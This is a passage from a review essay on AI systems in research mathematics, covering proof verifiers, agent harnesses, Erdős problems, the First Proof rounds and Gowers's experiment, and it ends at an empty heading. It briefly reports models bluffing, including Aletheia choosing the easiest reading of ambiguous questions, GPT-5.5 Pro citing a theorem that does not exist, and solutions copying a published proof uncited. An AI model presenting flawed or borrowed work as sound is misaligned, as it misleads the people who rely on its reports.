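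A verifier that rejected everything would never let a false proof through, so Nie and colleagues allowed each method to reject at most 5% of the correct solutions and measured how many incorrect ones it caught. They deliberately used weak models to simulate problems beyond a model's own ability. On solutions to research problems, a majority-style vote among 16 separate judgements caught 35.9% of the incorrect ones. OSVerify caught 58.0% with the same model, and 62.3% after further training of the validator.

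Nie and colleagues also give a formula for what this saves. If p is the share of candidate solutions that are correct, c the share of incorrect ones that the verifier catches, and r the share of correct ones that it wrongly rejects, then an expert has to read on average

1 + (1 − p)(1 − c) / (p(1 − r))

candidates for each correct one. If one candidate in a hundred is correct and r is 5%, this comes to about 68 with voting and 45 with OSVerify. That is a useful saving, but 45 is still a lot of reading. The research set was also small, with 35 correct solutions, and the researchers picked each threshold using the same solutions on which they reported the results, so the method might do somewhat worse on new ones.

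With stronger models, OSVerify has found errors that other checks missed. It reported a mistake in each of eleven preprints from OpenAI, and experts confirmed the mistakes, though the main conclusions still held. It also found an error in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem open for more than fifty years. Twelve earlier rounds of AI review had found nothing. According to Liu, those rounds used models including GPT-6 Astra, while OSVerify ran on the older GPT-5.6 Sol, so a more powerful model can't explain the difference.

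### Working with a mathematician

Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician is designed for a person to steer. The user first talks to a coordinating agent, which asks them to clarify the question and proposes a list of goals. Once the user approves the goals, the agent opens a "workstream" for each one. Each workstream has its own coordinator, which can call on other agents to search the literature, write code or attempt proofs. The workstream must produce a written report, and the software does not let the coordinator mark it as finished until all the reviewing agents have approved it.

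If a workstream fails, the system keeps the report with a prominent warning, so that the user and the agents can learn from it. In some failures, which the developers call a "death spiral", the writer and reviewer keep disagreeing and the argument gets worse with each revision. Zheng and colleagues say early users have learned to recognize this and to trust the output less.

The mathematician Marc Lackenby used the system on a question from the Kourovka Notebook, a collection of open problems about groups. A group can be described by a list of generators and a list of equations that they satisfy. The four rotations of a square, for example, need one generator a and one equation, a⁴ = 1. Without the equation, the group becomes infinite. If the unnecessary equation a⁸ = 1 is added, removing either equation leaves the group finite. The question was whether every finite group has a description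 in which removing any single equation makes the group infinite.

The coordinator started one workstream to prove this and another to disprove it. One of the agents found two descriptions without the property but recognized that they did not disprove the statement, because the same groups might have other descriptions with it. A reviewing agent noticed a possible way to prove the statement, and the workstream wrote it up. A reviewer then found a gap in the proof. Lackenby read the rejected proof, saw "a really, really clever proof strategy" in it and realized how to fill the gap, which proved the statement.

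A system that reported only accepted proofs would have discarded this one. Lackenby concluded that the system works best when the user knows the area.

### With and without a harness

Liu's notes compare models on their own with models inside these harnesses. The table lists the five cases where the task was to solve a problem.

| Problem | Model alone | With a harness | Time with the harness |
|---|---|---|---|
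| Conjugacy in algebraic groups | GPT-5.5 Pro: wrong proof | Rethlas with GPT-5.5: correct proof apart from one citation | 44 minutes |
| Roots of matroid polynomials | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra: incomplete | Rethlas with GPT-5.6 Sol: counterexample | 4 h 59 min |
| Tangent bundles for matroids | GPT-5.5 Pro: no progress | Danus with GPT-5.5: solved | about 5 days |
| Rational curves without the detour | GPT-6 Astra Pro with expert guidance: no solution | Pharos with GPT-6 Astra: new proof | 19 h 57 min |
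| Manin constant conjecture | GPT-6 Astra: many rounds of expert guidance needed | Rethlas and OSVerify with GPT-6 Astra: proof without guidance | not given |

These are selected cases, reported by people who built the systems, and Liu describes the notes as biased. The selection matters most for the tangent bundle problem. Ronnie Cheng had already solved it and told Liu that GPT-5.5 Pro could not prove the main results. Cheng then held back the paper so that the group could try its own systems. The group took up the problem after hearing that the model had failed, so the comparison could hardly have favoured the model. Cheng also knew that an answer existed and which properties it should have, so Danus had some of the help that an exercise gives.

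The comparisons between a model alone and a harness are also not always even. In the question about algebraic groups, the model alone was GPT-5.5 Pro on its website, whereas Rethlas used GPT-5.5 to write and GPT-5.4 to check. The harnesses also usually used far more computing time. The closest thing to a controlled experiment has the same weakness. Three runs of Rethlas failed on the tangent bundles, while Danus succeeded with the same models for its workers and verifier. Jihao Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to the organization of the work. But Danus also had seven workers instead of one, had a main agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, and consulted GPT-5.5 Pro 13 times, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the fact graph.

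The First Proof round of October 2026 is a fairer comparison because outside experts graded the proofs. In that round, a large harness raised GPT-6 Astra's score from seven to nine out of ten problems. A harness clearly helps, but probably less than the table suggests.

Missing knowledge in the model can't fully explain what the models lacked, since a harness leaves the model itself unchanged. Sometimes the difficulty was finding the relevant knowledge. In Anderson's problem, Rethlas could apply Jensen's theorem soon after the search found it.

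Reliability was also a weakness, as GPT-5.5 Pro's wrong proof about algebraic groups shows, but checking alone wasn't enough. On the tangent bundle problem, Rethlas kept confusing closely related notions and its verifier rejected every draft, so checking caught the errors but didn't lead to a correct proof. Danus got further by dividing the work into claims small enough to state exactly and trying several approaches to each. In that case, Rethlas seems to have lacked this way of organizing the work and the extra computing it allowed.

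Models differ in how much organization they need. Pharos dropped the outside consultant and several other parts of Danus because GPT-6 Astra did not need them. Liu expects harnesses to remain useful for tasks too long to fit in a model's context, but expects the parts that make up for a model's weaknesses to tend to disappear.

Jihao Liu and colleagues write that when a problem needs an idea that no single call to a model would propose, extra workers and longer runs only make the system repeat itself. They saw this in a project on foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers. Danus divided the problem into five classes on its own and solved three of them by a method the experts had not expected. It was stuck on the other two, for which people already had a clear and simple approach, until an expert suggested a technique.

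## Does success on exercises carry over to unsolved problems?

A harness can organize and check ideas, but the model has to produce them, and much of a model's training is on problems with known answers. In the winter of 2025–26, Google DeepMind tested how well such training transfers by running one system, Aletheia, on olympiad problems, doctoral-level exercises and open questions.

### One system on exercises and open problems

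Aletheia is a cycle of three agents built on Google's Gemini Deep Think model. A generator writes a solution in ordinary prose, a verifier looks for errors, and a reviser tries to repair them. The cycle ends when the verifier approves a solution or it reaches a preset limit on attempts, so Aletheia often reports that it has no answer. Feng and colleagues made the verifier a separate agent because they noticed that a model can recognize a flaw in a finished proof that it overlooked while writing. They suggest that the model may overlook such flaws because training rewards bluffing, or because a long chain of reasoning towards a wrong answer makes that answer look more probable.

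Feng and colleagues first measured how much extra computing alone improved Deep Think's results. They gave it 30 olympiad-style problems without any tools, ran it once per problem at each level of computing, and had experts mark the proofs. Accuracy rose as they increased the computing by orders of magnitude, then levelled off. A version from January 2026 needed only about a hundredth of the computing for the same score. On the company's own set of doctoral-level exercises, accuracy followed a similar pattern but was much lower. The experts also found that mistakes and invented facts made the model unreliable in long arguments, so the team turned from adding computing to building an agent.

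The agent did better than Deep Think on both sets of exercises. It then did far worse on the 700 open Erdős problems.

| Problems | Problems Aletheia answered | Accuracy of those answers |
|---|---|---|
| 30 olympiad-style problems | 29 | 96% |
| Doctoral-level exercises | under 60% | over 82% |
| 700 open Erdős problems | 212 (30%) | 6.5% |

The last figure comes from the 200 answers that mathematicians could definitely mark right or wrong. Only 13 of these correctly answered the intended question. The rest had flawed proofs or, in 50 cases, misread the question. Nine of the 13 answers were already in the literature. Aletheia had found five of those nine there and had apparently worked out the other four itself. The remaining four were new, but two of them settled only part of a problem. Even counting those two, the yield is 4 in 700, or about 0.6%.

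The verifier seems to have let through flawed proofs at a similar rate on exercises and open problems. Suppose Aletheia answered 60 of every 100 doctoral exercises and got 82% of those right. It then solved about 49, answered 11 wrongly and left 40 blank, so it gave wrong answers to about a fifth of the 51 it failed to solve. On the Erdős problems, it gave flawed answers to 137 of the 687 it failed to solve, also about a fifth. Right answers were heavily outnumbered on the open problems because Aletheia could solve almost none of them, compared with about half of the exercises.

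Aletheia also misread questions, tending to choose the reading that was easiest to answer when the wording was ambiguous. Textbook exercises give it little opportunity to do this, because textbook authors usually make the intended meaning clear. Erdős often wrote for colleagues who would know what he meant, so his wording could be ambiguous to others.

Part of the gap between Aletheia's exercise scores and its Erdős results comes from a difference in models. The Erdős run used a base model from November 2025, which Feng and colleagues describe as substantially weaker than the January model behind the exercise scores.

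### A test question that became a paper

In one case, success on a problem with a known answer led directly to a new result. Tony Feng, who co-leads the Aletheia project, had worked with Zhiwei Yun and Wei Zhang on a formula in arithmetic geometry, which applies geometric methods to questions about whole numbers. The formula depends on constants called eigenweights. They had calculated some of these constants but had no general expression for them.

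The mathematicians already knew the answer for one family of eigenweights, and the problem became a question in an internal test. At first no model could solve it. The models got closer as the developers gave them more computing power, and eventually the olympiad version of Deep Think found the answer. The mathematicians preferred its solution to their own and replaced the original proofs in their paper with it.

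They then asked Aletheia for the eigenweights they did not know, making one request for each of three types of group. Aletheia answered all three correctly, using methods from algebraic combinatorics that the mathematicians were not familiar with. Deep Think, which used the same base model and a similar amount of computing, failed on all three. Feng wrote the resulting paper, but all of its mathematical content came from Aletheia.

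The open question here was a more general form of the test question, so it was only a short step from a known answer to an unknown one. Experts in the subject had also decided that eigenweights were worth calculating. Feng and colleagues say that this paper and two others came from a wider effort to test the system on research problems, and that the system made no progress by itself on most of those problems.

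They grade such results by autonomy as well as significance. A result can be primarily human, a collaboration in which both sides contributed something essential, or essentially autonomous. They class the eigenweights paper as essentially autonomous and of publication grade. Their best Erdős result, the solution of problem 1051, was also autonomous but only of minor novelty. Erdős and Ronald Graham asked in 1980 whether the sum 1/(a₁a₂) + 1/(a₂a₃) + … must be irrational when the whole numbers a₁, a₂, … grow fast enough. People and AI then generalized the solution together in a research paper, which a system described in *LeanMarathon* (2026) later formalized in 8,513 lines of Lean.

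In one of the collaborations, Aletheia supplied an outline and the main ideas for a theorem about systems of interacting particles, and Joonkyung Lee and Jaehyeon Seo worked out the proof, a reversal of the usual roles. None of the results reached the top two levels of significance. As of February 2026, Feng and colleagues knew of no autonomous result by any system that came close to the standard of the five leading journals.

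### The first Erdős solutions

Most early reports about Erdős problems came from people who had tried a model on a problem and announced a success. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Thomas Bloom, who runs the catalogue of Erdős problems, replied that the model had only found papers he didn't know about, which made the work a useful literature search rather than original discovery.

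In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several Erdős problems, and Harmonic's Aristotle system formalized them in Lean. Liu notes that Problem 397 was nearly the same as a question on a 2012 test for choosing China's olympiad team. Problem 728 was open, but it was minor and could be solved with known methods. Feng and colleagues list four Erdős problems for which people announced AI solutions as new before someone found earlier ones. In their experience, this rarely happens with human results. They think it happened here because the solutions were so simple that nobody had paid attention to them. They conclude that many of the problems had stayed open because they were obscure.

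That explanation doesn't fit problem 1196, which Liam Price, who had no formal training in mathematics, solved with ChatGPT in April. The problem, from 1966, is about sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another. Specialists had worked on it and had always begun by translating it into the language of probability, whereas the model solved it in its original form. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto who had been unimpressed by the earlier solutions, called this one "reasonably interesting" in Castelvecchi (2026), *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*

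### First Proof

Individual successes don't give a success rate, because nobody knows how many failures went unreported. The mathematicians behind First Proof wanted a fixed set of questions that were typical of research and that no model could have seen. In February 2026 they released ten problems from their own work. Most were lemmas, smaller statements that a mathematician proves on the way to a theorem. The authors had already found proofs of at most five pages, but they had not published them and kept the answers encrypted until the deadline of 13 February, eight days after the release. (A sketch of one solution was online after all.)

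Anyone could take part, and the organizers neither supervised the attempts nor graded the results. OpenAI said six of its solutions were probably correct. People soon found a mistake in one, and experts seem to have accepted the other five. OpenAI writes in *First Proof submissions* that people chose the best of a few attempts for some problems, and that its process was not a properly controlled evaluation.

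Google DeepMind ran Aletheia twice on the ten problems without human help. Together the runs solved six, according to a majority of the experts Google DeepMind consulted, though two of the seven who read the solution to Problem 8 rejected it. One run solved four problems and the other solved five. Both runs returned nothing on the remaining four, which is more useful to a mathematician than a wrong proof. OpenAI and Google DeepMind together solved eight of the ten.

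Before releasing the problems, the organizers had found that GPT-5.2 Pro, a public model, could already solve two of those eight, Problems 9 and 10. By contrast, Problem 7 had appeared as an open problem in a book. Of Aletheia's six solutions, Feng and colleagues thought only the one to Problem 7 would have been worth publishing by itself if the human proof had not existed.

A lemma from current research doesn't come with a textbook chapter that suggests the method, as an exercise does. But as with an exercise, somebody has already decided exactly what to prove and knows that a short proof exists. Adamczewski and Bloom quote Litt's remark that finding the statement of a crucial lemma is often much harder than proving it.

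### The second round

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the next round, which the organizers ran themselves. Contributors promised not to discuss their problems with any AI system unless it retained no data. Under the same condition, the organizers tried each problem on several models for up to 30 minutes, and the models solved none of the ten final problems. In late May the organizers gave the ten problems to four systems, each with 24 hours and no further human input. Thirty specialists then graded the solutions without knowing which system had written each one. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

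ProofCouncil gave passing answers to six problems. It had no answer to another because of a fault in OpenAI's service, and First Proof later raised its total to seven. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by itself and a harness from UCLA each gave five passing answers. Princeton's Momus, which also had technical faults, gave one. Aletheia could not enter because the rules allowed only publicly available models.

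The contributors had also recorded in advance how hard they thought their problems were, so it is possible to check whether the problems that take people longest are also the hardest for AI.

| Problem | What the contributors said about its difficulty | Systems that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Computability | several days | 3 of 4 |
| 2. Discrete geometry | possibly years, but quick for someone who knows a published proof | 3 of 4 |
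| 3. Discrete probability | hard to judge; needs a link to another conjecture | 1 of 4 |
| 4. Metric geometry | two weeks at a third of working time | 0 of 4 |
| 5. Stochastic equations | four to five weeks | 1 of 4 |
| 6. Lattices | four to five months | 2 of 3 |
| 7. Combinatorial topology | three or four hours | 4 of 4 |
| 8. Matroids | suitable for an advanced graduate student | 0 of 4 |
| 9. Algebraic combinatorics | fairly short for someone who knows the trick | 3 of 4 |
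| 10. Operator algebras | two to three weeks for a strong graduate student | 0 of 4 |

The problem that people solved fastest was also the easiest for AI, but for the other problems, difficulty for people did not match difficulty for AI. Two systems gave essentially flawless proofs of the lattice problem, which had taken two mathematicians months of serious effort. No system solved the matroid problem, although its contributors considered it a technical result that a student could prove. They had estimated that an advanced AI system had a 40–50% chance of completing the last step.

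How close a problem was to the published literature seems to have mattered more. Richard Schwartz adapted Problem 2 from his proof, published in 2025, of an old conjecture about paper Möbius bands. He wrote beforehand that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution that did not resemble his. All three successful systems followed his proof, in places line by line, and two didn't cite it. *最严苛数学能力测试结果出炉* (王, 2026) reports that Lauren Williams, one of the organizers, thought the unsolved problems were further from earlier publications in subject and line of proof, but not necessarily harder.

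This makes the successful problems look more like exercises than their origin suggests. A proof in the literature that a solver can translate serves the same purpose as a textbook chapter, though the solver still has to find it. ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 5 is the best evidence that the results involve more than translating known proofs. It used a known technique in a different way from the contributors and proved a somewhat stronger intermediate result, and all three referees rated it essentially flawless.

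Failed solutions often went through routine steps in great detail and then hurried over the hardest one, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments". On Problem 4, GPT-5.5 Pro cited an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who contributed the problem, for a theorem practically identical to what it had to prove. The paper contains no such theorem. A student who left such a gap in an exercise would lose some marks, but in a research paper the missing step may be the whole result.

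By the third round, in October, GPT-6 Astra had reached seven solved problems and ProofCouncil nine. For the other three systems, *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) lists four for MerLean, three for Anthropic's Siege, which declined to answer five of the problems, and none for Humanize, the only one built on an open-weight model (one that anyone can download). Every problem was solved by at least one system. The problems and the marking rules had both changed between rounds, so the rise in scores is only a rough measure of progress.

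### Formal proofs of open problems

AlphaProof Nexus, another Google DeepMind agent, writes its proofs in Lean, which rules out invalid ones. It starts from a file containing a formal statement, with marked places where it can insert a proof or a missing value, such as whether the conjecture is true. In May 2026, *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* reported that the agent had solved nine of 353 Erdős problems (2.5%), including two that had been open for 56 years. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures (9%) from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences.

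The cost was a few hundred dollars per problem, which seems to cover only successful attempts. On the Erdős list, there were about 38 failures for every success. If each failure cost as much as a success, the full cost per solution was closer to ten thousand dollars.

Lean could guarantee that the proofs were correct, but not that the formal statements meant what Erdős had intended. Adamczewski and Bloom found that the nine results belonged to seven numbered problems, only four of which were unambiguously resolved. In Problem 741, for instance, "density" has several meanings. The agent disproved the statement for one, proved part of it for another and left a third open. This is a milder version of Aletheia's trouble with misreadings, and it arose even though people had written the formal statements.

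The agent's more elaborate parts appear to have mattered less than the model and the checker. A basic loop, in which a model writes Lean code and revises it after each error message, solved the same nine problems, although *Eureka* (2026) notes that the loop cost more on the hardest ones. By October, the prover in *h1* (2026) had a success rate of 69% per attempt on six of the statements, compared with 72% for the full agent.

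Later yields were higher. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI posed about 4,000 open problems to a model and released 372 results in October, or roughly 9%. Again, the sets of problems are too different to compare this figure directly with Aletheia's 0.6% or Nexus's 2.5%.

FrontierMath Erdős allows a better comparison because every model had the same 68 problems and a budget of $300 per problem. Bloom chose problems whose solutions would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 90% and 83% on Tier 4 of the original FrontierMath, solved none. Some of the failures may have come from difficulty formalizing proofs, since the models sometimes had to rebuild standard results missing from Lean's library.

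Adamczewski and Bloom then let Astra try again, often with a larger budget. The extra attempts raised the number of problems solved from two to five and brought the total cost to more than $220,000. Astra solved one of the five in all six attempts, another in all four, and the other three at least once. Another 56 problems remained unsolved after 172 attempts, so for most of the problems a few more attempts at this level of spending did not help.

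### What people expected

In March 2025, Litt bet Tamay Besiroglu, one of the creators of FrontierMath, that by 2030 AI would not be able to autonomously write papers as good as the best few of 2025 at a cost comparable to a human expert's. Litt offered three-to-one odds, implying he thought his chance of losing was below 25%, but by February 2026 he expected to lose.

Other forecasts from that period also underestimated how fast AI would improve. Tao guessed that AI would need several years to solve the hardest FrontierMath problems, and Epoch AI guessed decades for some of them. Both estimates had proved too long by September 2026. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, told Castelvecchi in May 2026 that a year earlier people had thought language models might never get beyond their training data.

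Even forecasts made in 2026 were soon out of date. In the same article, dated 21 May, Litt was puzzled that AI was not already making big discoveries, given how much mathematics the models knew and how well they could reason. The day before, OpenAI had announced that an AI had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. Thang Luong, who heads a reasoning team at Google DeepMind, hoped that AI and mathematicians might jointly win a Fields Medal by 2030. Two months after the article, Alpöge used Claude to find the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture.

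Sceptics such as Bloom and Litt were right that many of the first AI solutions to Erdős problems were already in the literature or very easy. Their judgements of existing results have been much more accurate than anyone's estimates of how long the next advance would take.

### Did the exercise scores predict this?

In 2022, a reader of Woit's blog expected AI to progress from school mathematics to competitions and then to research, which was roughly the right order. AI reached olympiad gold in July 2025, produced the eigenweights paper by January 2026 and disproved the unit distance conjecture in May 2026.

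Students normally pass their qualifying exams before they publish a theorem, but AI produced original results while it was still failing many exercises. Even with a stronger base model than the one that had found the eigenweights, Aletheia left more than 40% of the doctoral exercises unanswered. When AI resolved the unit distance conjecture, the best published score on FrontierMath Tier 4 was 48%.

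One reason is that an exercise score is an average, whereas a discovery needs only one success. A system with a 1% chance of solving each of 700 independent problems would almost certainly solve at least one, since the chance of failing on all of them is 0.99⁷⁰⁰, or less than one in a thousand. But it would still be almost useless to someone who needed help with a particular problem. The date of the first discovery therefore depends on both how good the model is and how many problems people try it on, and an exercise score doesn't measure the number of tries.

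It is harder to tell whether skill at exercises causes skill at research. New models usually improve on both, but they also have more computing power, better training and better tools than older ones. Scores on both could therefore rise together either because practice on exercises helped with research or because some general improvement helped with both. Cases in which a model improves on one but not the other are more informative.

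With the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, *Eureka* proves 670 of 672 problems from PutnamBench, a collection of problems from an American contest for undergraduates. Humanize, built on the open-weight model Kimi K3, solved none of the ten research problems in October's First Proof. Epoch AI had put open-weight models about four months behind the leading ones on general benchmarks, but First Proof's reviewers found Humanize generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was ten months old. The two results come from different models in different harnesses, and a poor harness could explain part of Humanize's failure. Still, they give reason not to infer research ability from a nearly perfect score on contest problems.

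No system in these tests did well on research problems while doing badly on exercises. Skill at exercises may be necessary for research, or whatever makes a model good at research may also make it good at exercises. Researchers could test this by training two otherwise identical models, one on many more exercises than the other, and giving both the same open problems.

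## Can AI produce a competitive dissertation?

Mathematicians who introduce a new quantity in combinatorics, the study of finite arrangements, can usually think of more questions about it than they have time to answer. Doctoral supervisors value papers with many such questions, because some are likely to be fairly easy and answering one gives a new student confidence. In the spring of 2026 Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medallist, gave several of these questions to an AI model instead of a student. He published the results on 8 May in *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* (2026).

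### How large do the numbers have to be?

The questions came from a paper by the number theorist Melvyn Nathanson about sums of sets of integers. As in the textbook exercise on sums, k integers have at least 2k − 1 different sums of two members. They have at most k(k + 1)/2, so four integers have between 7 and 10, and every number in that range is possible:

| Set | Different sums of two members |
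|---|---|
| {0, 1, 2, 3} | 7 |
| {0, 1, 2, 4} | 8 |
| {0, 1, 2, 5} | 9 |
| {0, 1, 4, 6} | 10 |

Nathanson wanted to know how large the integers have to be to produce every possible number of sums. For sets of four, the integers from 0 to 6 are enough, as the table shows. Nathanson had proved that for sets of k integers, those from 0 to 2ᵏ − 1 are always enough, and asked whether anyone could lower this bound, which is more than a million for k = 20.

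After 17 minutes, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro found sets whose largest member grows only in proportion to k². Slower growth is impossible because, if the k members lie between 0 and N, the sums of two members lie between 0 and 2N, and that range must hold k(k + 1)/2 different sums.

Both constructions join a run of evenly spaced numbers, which has few sums, to a Sidon set, which has as many sums as possible. Gowers thinks that Nathanson's proof, when unravelled, uses powers of 2, such as {1, 2, 4, 8}, as its Sidon set. The model used a much more compact one. Twenty powers of 2 run from 1 to 524,288, whereas a Sidon set of 20 integers can fit between 0 and 283. Compact Sidon sets are well known, and using one here is an obvious idea once somebody has described Nathanson's proof in this way. Gowers could not tell whether the model had found the idea by the same reasoning.

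The model also easily handled a variant in which no member may be added to itself. Gowers then asked about sums of h members, where h is at least 3, and was much less optimistic. For these sums, some totals never occur when counting how many different sums a set has. For example, three integers can have 7, 9 or 10 different sums of three members, but never 8. Isaac Rajagopal, a student at MIT, had spent a summer at an undergraduate research programme working out exactly which numbers occur when k is large. The Decoder's *Fields Medalist says ChatGPT 5.5 Pro delivered "PhD-level" math research* reports that Gowers gave the model Rajagopal's paper. Rajagopal's sets gave a bound that grew exponentially with k, and the model's task was to improve it.

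| What Gowers asked for | Thinking time | What came back |
|---|---|---|
| A better bound for sums of two | 17 min 5 s | A bound proportional to k² |
| The argument written as a preprint | 2 min 23 s | A short paper |
| A better bound for sums of h | 16 min 41 s | Roughly, 2 to the power √k instead of 2ᵏ |
| The argument written as a preprint | 47 min 39 s | A second paper |
| A polynomial bound, meaning a fixed power of k for each h | 13 min 33 s | A promising approach with some technical statements to check |
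| A check of those statements | 9 min 12 s | The completed check |
| The argument written as a preprint | 31 min 40 s | A third paper |

The five steps on sums of h members took just under two hours, including 54 minutes for the polynomial bound. Gowers says that he did nothing clever with the prompts and contributed no mathematics. He had even misjudged the main difficulty. Rajagopal later explained to him that it was constructing the sets, which becomes much more complicated as h grows. Gowers had thought it was not knowing which numbers of sums can occur, but Rajagopal had already settled that for large k.

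### The idea that impressed Rajagopal

Rajagopal had built the sets partly out of chains in which each number is a fixed multiple of the one before. A simple chain, with a 0 added, is 0, 1, 2, 4, 8. There are fifteen ways to choose two members, but they have only twelve different sums, because

1 + 1 = 2 + 0, 2 + 2 = 4 + 0 and 4 + 4 = 8 + 0.

A longer chain has more of these coincidences, so Rajagopal could adjust the number of sums by changing the chain's length. But long chains contain enormous numbers. Rajagopal asked the model, through Gowers, whether sets of much smaller numbers could behave similarly. Rajagopal had no idea whether such sets existed or how to start building them.

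The model's solution was to break the chain into separate pairs. The set 0, 5, 7, 10, 14 contains two pairs, 5 with 10 and 7 with 14, and each gives one coincidence:

5 + 5 = 10 + 0 and 7 + 7 = 14 + 0.

The set has thirteen different sums. Because a new pair doesn't have to start where the last one ended, the numbers no longer need to keep doubling. A set of pairs has only about half as many coincidences as a chain of the same length, but that is enough for Rajagopal's argument. The model also had to rule out accidental coincidences between pairs, so it took the smaller number of each pair from a "dissociated" set, in which two different collections of up to h² members never have the same sum.

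Mathematicians have known how to construct such sets for decades, and the model used a fairly inefficient method. Rajagopal worked out that with a better one, the integers up to about k to the power 10h³ are enough for large k. For sums of three members, that is about k²⁷⁰, while the easy lower bound is about k³. So the model had shown that a polynomial bound exists, but the best bound is still unknown.

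Rajagopal called the model's first improvement a routine modification of the existing proof. The second was an idea Rajagopal would have been "very proud to come up with after a week or two of pondering" and, as far as Rajagopal could tell, was completely original. Most of the remaining proof closely follows Rajagopal's, with the new sets in place of the chains.

Gowers judged the result to be at the level of "a perfectly reasonable chapter in a combinatorics PhD". He did not think it amazing, because it relied heavily on Rajagopal's ideas. But a student would have needed a good deal of time to digest Rajagopal's paper, find the places where it could be improved and learn the algebra. The result would have been publishable if a person had produced it, but Gowers saw little point in sending it to a journal, since nobody needed the credit.

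His claim to have contributed nothing is fair, but the model still had human help, very similar to what a good supervisor gives a student. Nathanson had posed the problem. Rajagopal had supplied the framework and then asked for small sets that behave like chains, which is a much more precise request than "improve this bound".

### From a chapter to a dissertation

*The Dialectical Theorem* (2026) describes a typical five-year doctorate in mathematics before AI. The student spent two years on courses, reading and examinations, then two researching one or a few problems, while going to conferences and learning which questions interested people in the field. Writing everything up took about nine months. The defence was usually an easy talk, because the supervisor had already decided the work was good enough.

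A system that can write a chapter in two hours could write five in a day, but the chapters would not necessarily belong together. The results in a dissertation normally address a common question, and by the end the student should be able to explain why it was worth asking. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI works on a problem as part of a larger programme, whereas current models "don't have broader agendas", a weakness he described in The Washington Post's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (June 2026). Harnesses can now keep a system working towards one theorem for days, as Danus did with matroids, but people chose that theorem.

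AI should not be judged too strictly for relying on a mathematician to suggest questions. Many supervisors choose their students' first problem, and some good dissertations are little more than three papers with an introduction. Examiners who accept this from students could hardly reject a similar document from a machine just because a mathematician had suggested the questions. AI compares less well with students near the end of a doctorate, who are supposed to find their own questions.

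The model's use of the literature was helpful but uneven. It used a compact Sidon set where one was needed, but for dissociated sets it missed a standard construction that would have given a better bound. Citation was still a weakness of stronger models in First Proof's October round. Gowers found the first answer slightly rambling, and he did not try to read the second paper properly because he would first have had to read Rajagopal's. It was Rajagopal who explained the main idea to other people, in a guest section he wrote for Gowers's post, partly for friends studying computer science.

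Neither Gowers nor First Proof gave an AI system an oral examination. Judging by how current models handle follow-up questions, they could probably answer many of an examiner's questions in writing, but nobody seems to have tested this with a thesis committee.

No whole mathematics dissertation produced mainly by AI and judged by experts appears to have been published by early December 2026. The closest example is from soon after OpenAI released its Deep Research tool in early 2025. In *Can AI write your PhD dissertation for you?*, Andrew Maynard, who directs an initiative on the future of being human at Arizona State University, describes using the tool to produce a 400-page dissertation in about four days. He was greatly impressed despite its flaws, but no expert committee judged it. A linked series of AI papers, assessed as one body of work, would be nearly as informative, but the best-documented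 results are separate pieces, such as Gowers's and the paper on eigenweights that Feng and colleagues obtained from Aletheia.

There is direct evidence that AI can write a dissertation chapter, but not yet that it can write a whole dissertation. The mathematics is unlikely to be the obstacle. GPT-5.5 Pro is now several models behind, and AI has since helped to prove theorems far beyond what a committee would expect from a student.

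### The document and the training

A dissertation adds something to mathematics, and it is also evidence that its author has become a mathematician. Until recently a committee could judge both by reading it. Koberda (2026), in *Training Mathematicians in the Age of AI*, argues that because of AI, a strong thesis is no longer reliable evidence that its author has the technical skill, persistence, knowledge of a field and some judgement that writing one used to require. This is true even for students who never use AI, since a reader can't tell from the finished document how they worked.

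Thomas Koberda therefore sees the purpose of a doctorate as forming what the essay calls intellectual agency. This includes choosing questions, recognizing a bad argument and knowing when to ask for help, and it requires technical competence of one's own. Koberda distinguishes productive offloading, which uses a machine to remove drudgery, from premature offloading, which gives it a task that would have taught the student something needed later. For example, an experienced combinatorialist saves an afternoon by asking a model to look for a compact Sidon set, but a first-year student who does the same may never learn why compactness matters.

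Koberda proposes that students work in two modes, one without AI, to develop and test their own abilities, and one in which they may use it heavily. The dissertation would still contain a substantial mathematical contribution. It would also explain where the problem and ideas came from, which approaches failed, what other mathematicians should learn from the result, and which tasks the student gave to machines. The defence would matter more than it usually does now. Examiners might, for example, change a hypothesis and ask what goes wrong.

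Rajagopal's problem shows how such an examination could work. The model's dissociated set avoids coincidences among collections of up to h² members, although the problem only involves sums of h. An examiner could ask why the larger number is necessary. The full construction uses pairs u and mu, where the multiplier m can be as large as h. One member mu then counts as m copies of u, so a sum of h members can amount to h² copies. The examiner could then ask what happens when 0 is removed from the set 0, 5, 7, 10, 14. The coincidence 5 + 5 = 10 + 0 disappears, but another kind remains among sums of three, such as 5 + 5 + 14 = 10 + 7 + 7. A student who understood the proof could work this out at the board, while someone who had only copied the paper would probably struggle.

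Glickenstein (2026), in *Mathematics Graduate Training in the Age of AI*, makes similar proposals for each stage of a doctorate. Students would normally take timed qualifying exams without AI, but perhaps 20 to 30 percent of the marks would be for tasks such as finding the flaw in a proof or repairing a false theorem. Glickenstein would allow a mathematical claim in a dissertation only if the student could defend it independently.

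Several universities already have rules about AI in dissertations. Notre Dame's mathematics department prohibits AI-generated content unless the student has approval, and Arizona State lets each student's committee decide. Glickenstein points out that most such rules depend on students obeying them. A searching defence tests what the student knows even if the student has ignored the rules, but Koberda warns that personality, language, disability and nerves can affect how someone performs in an oral examination.

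### Advice to students and departments

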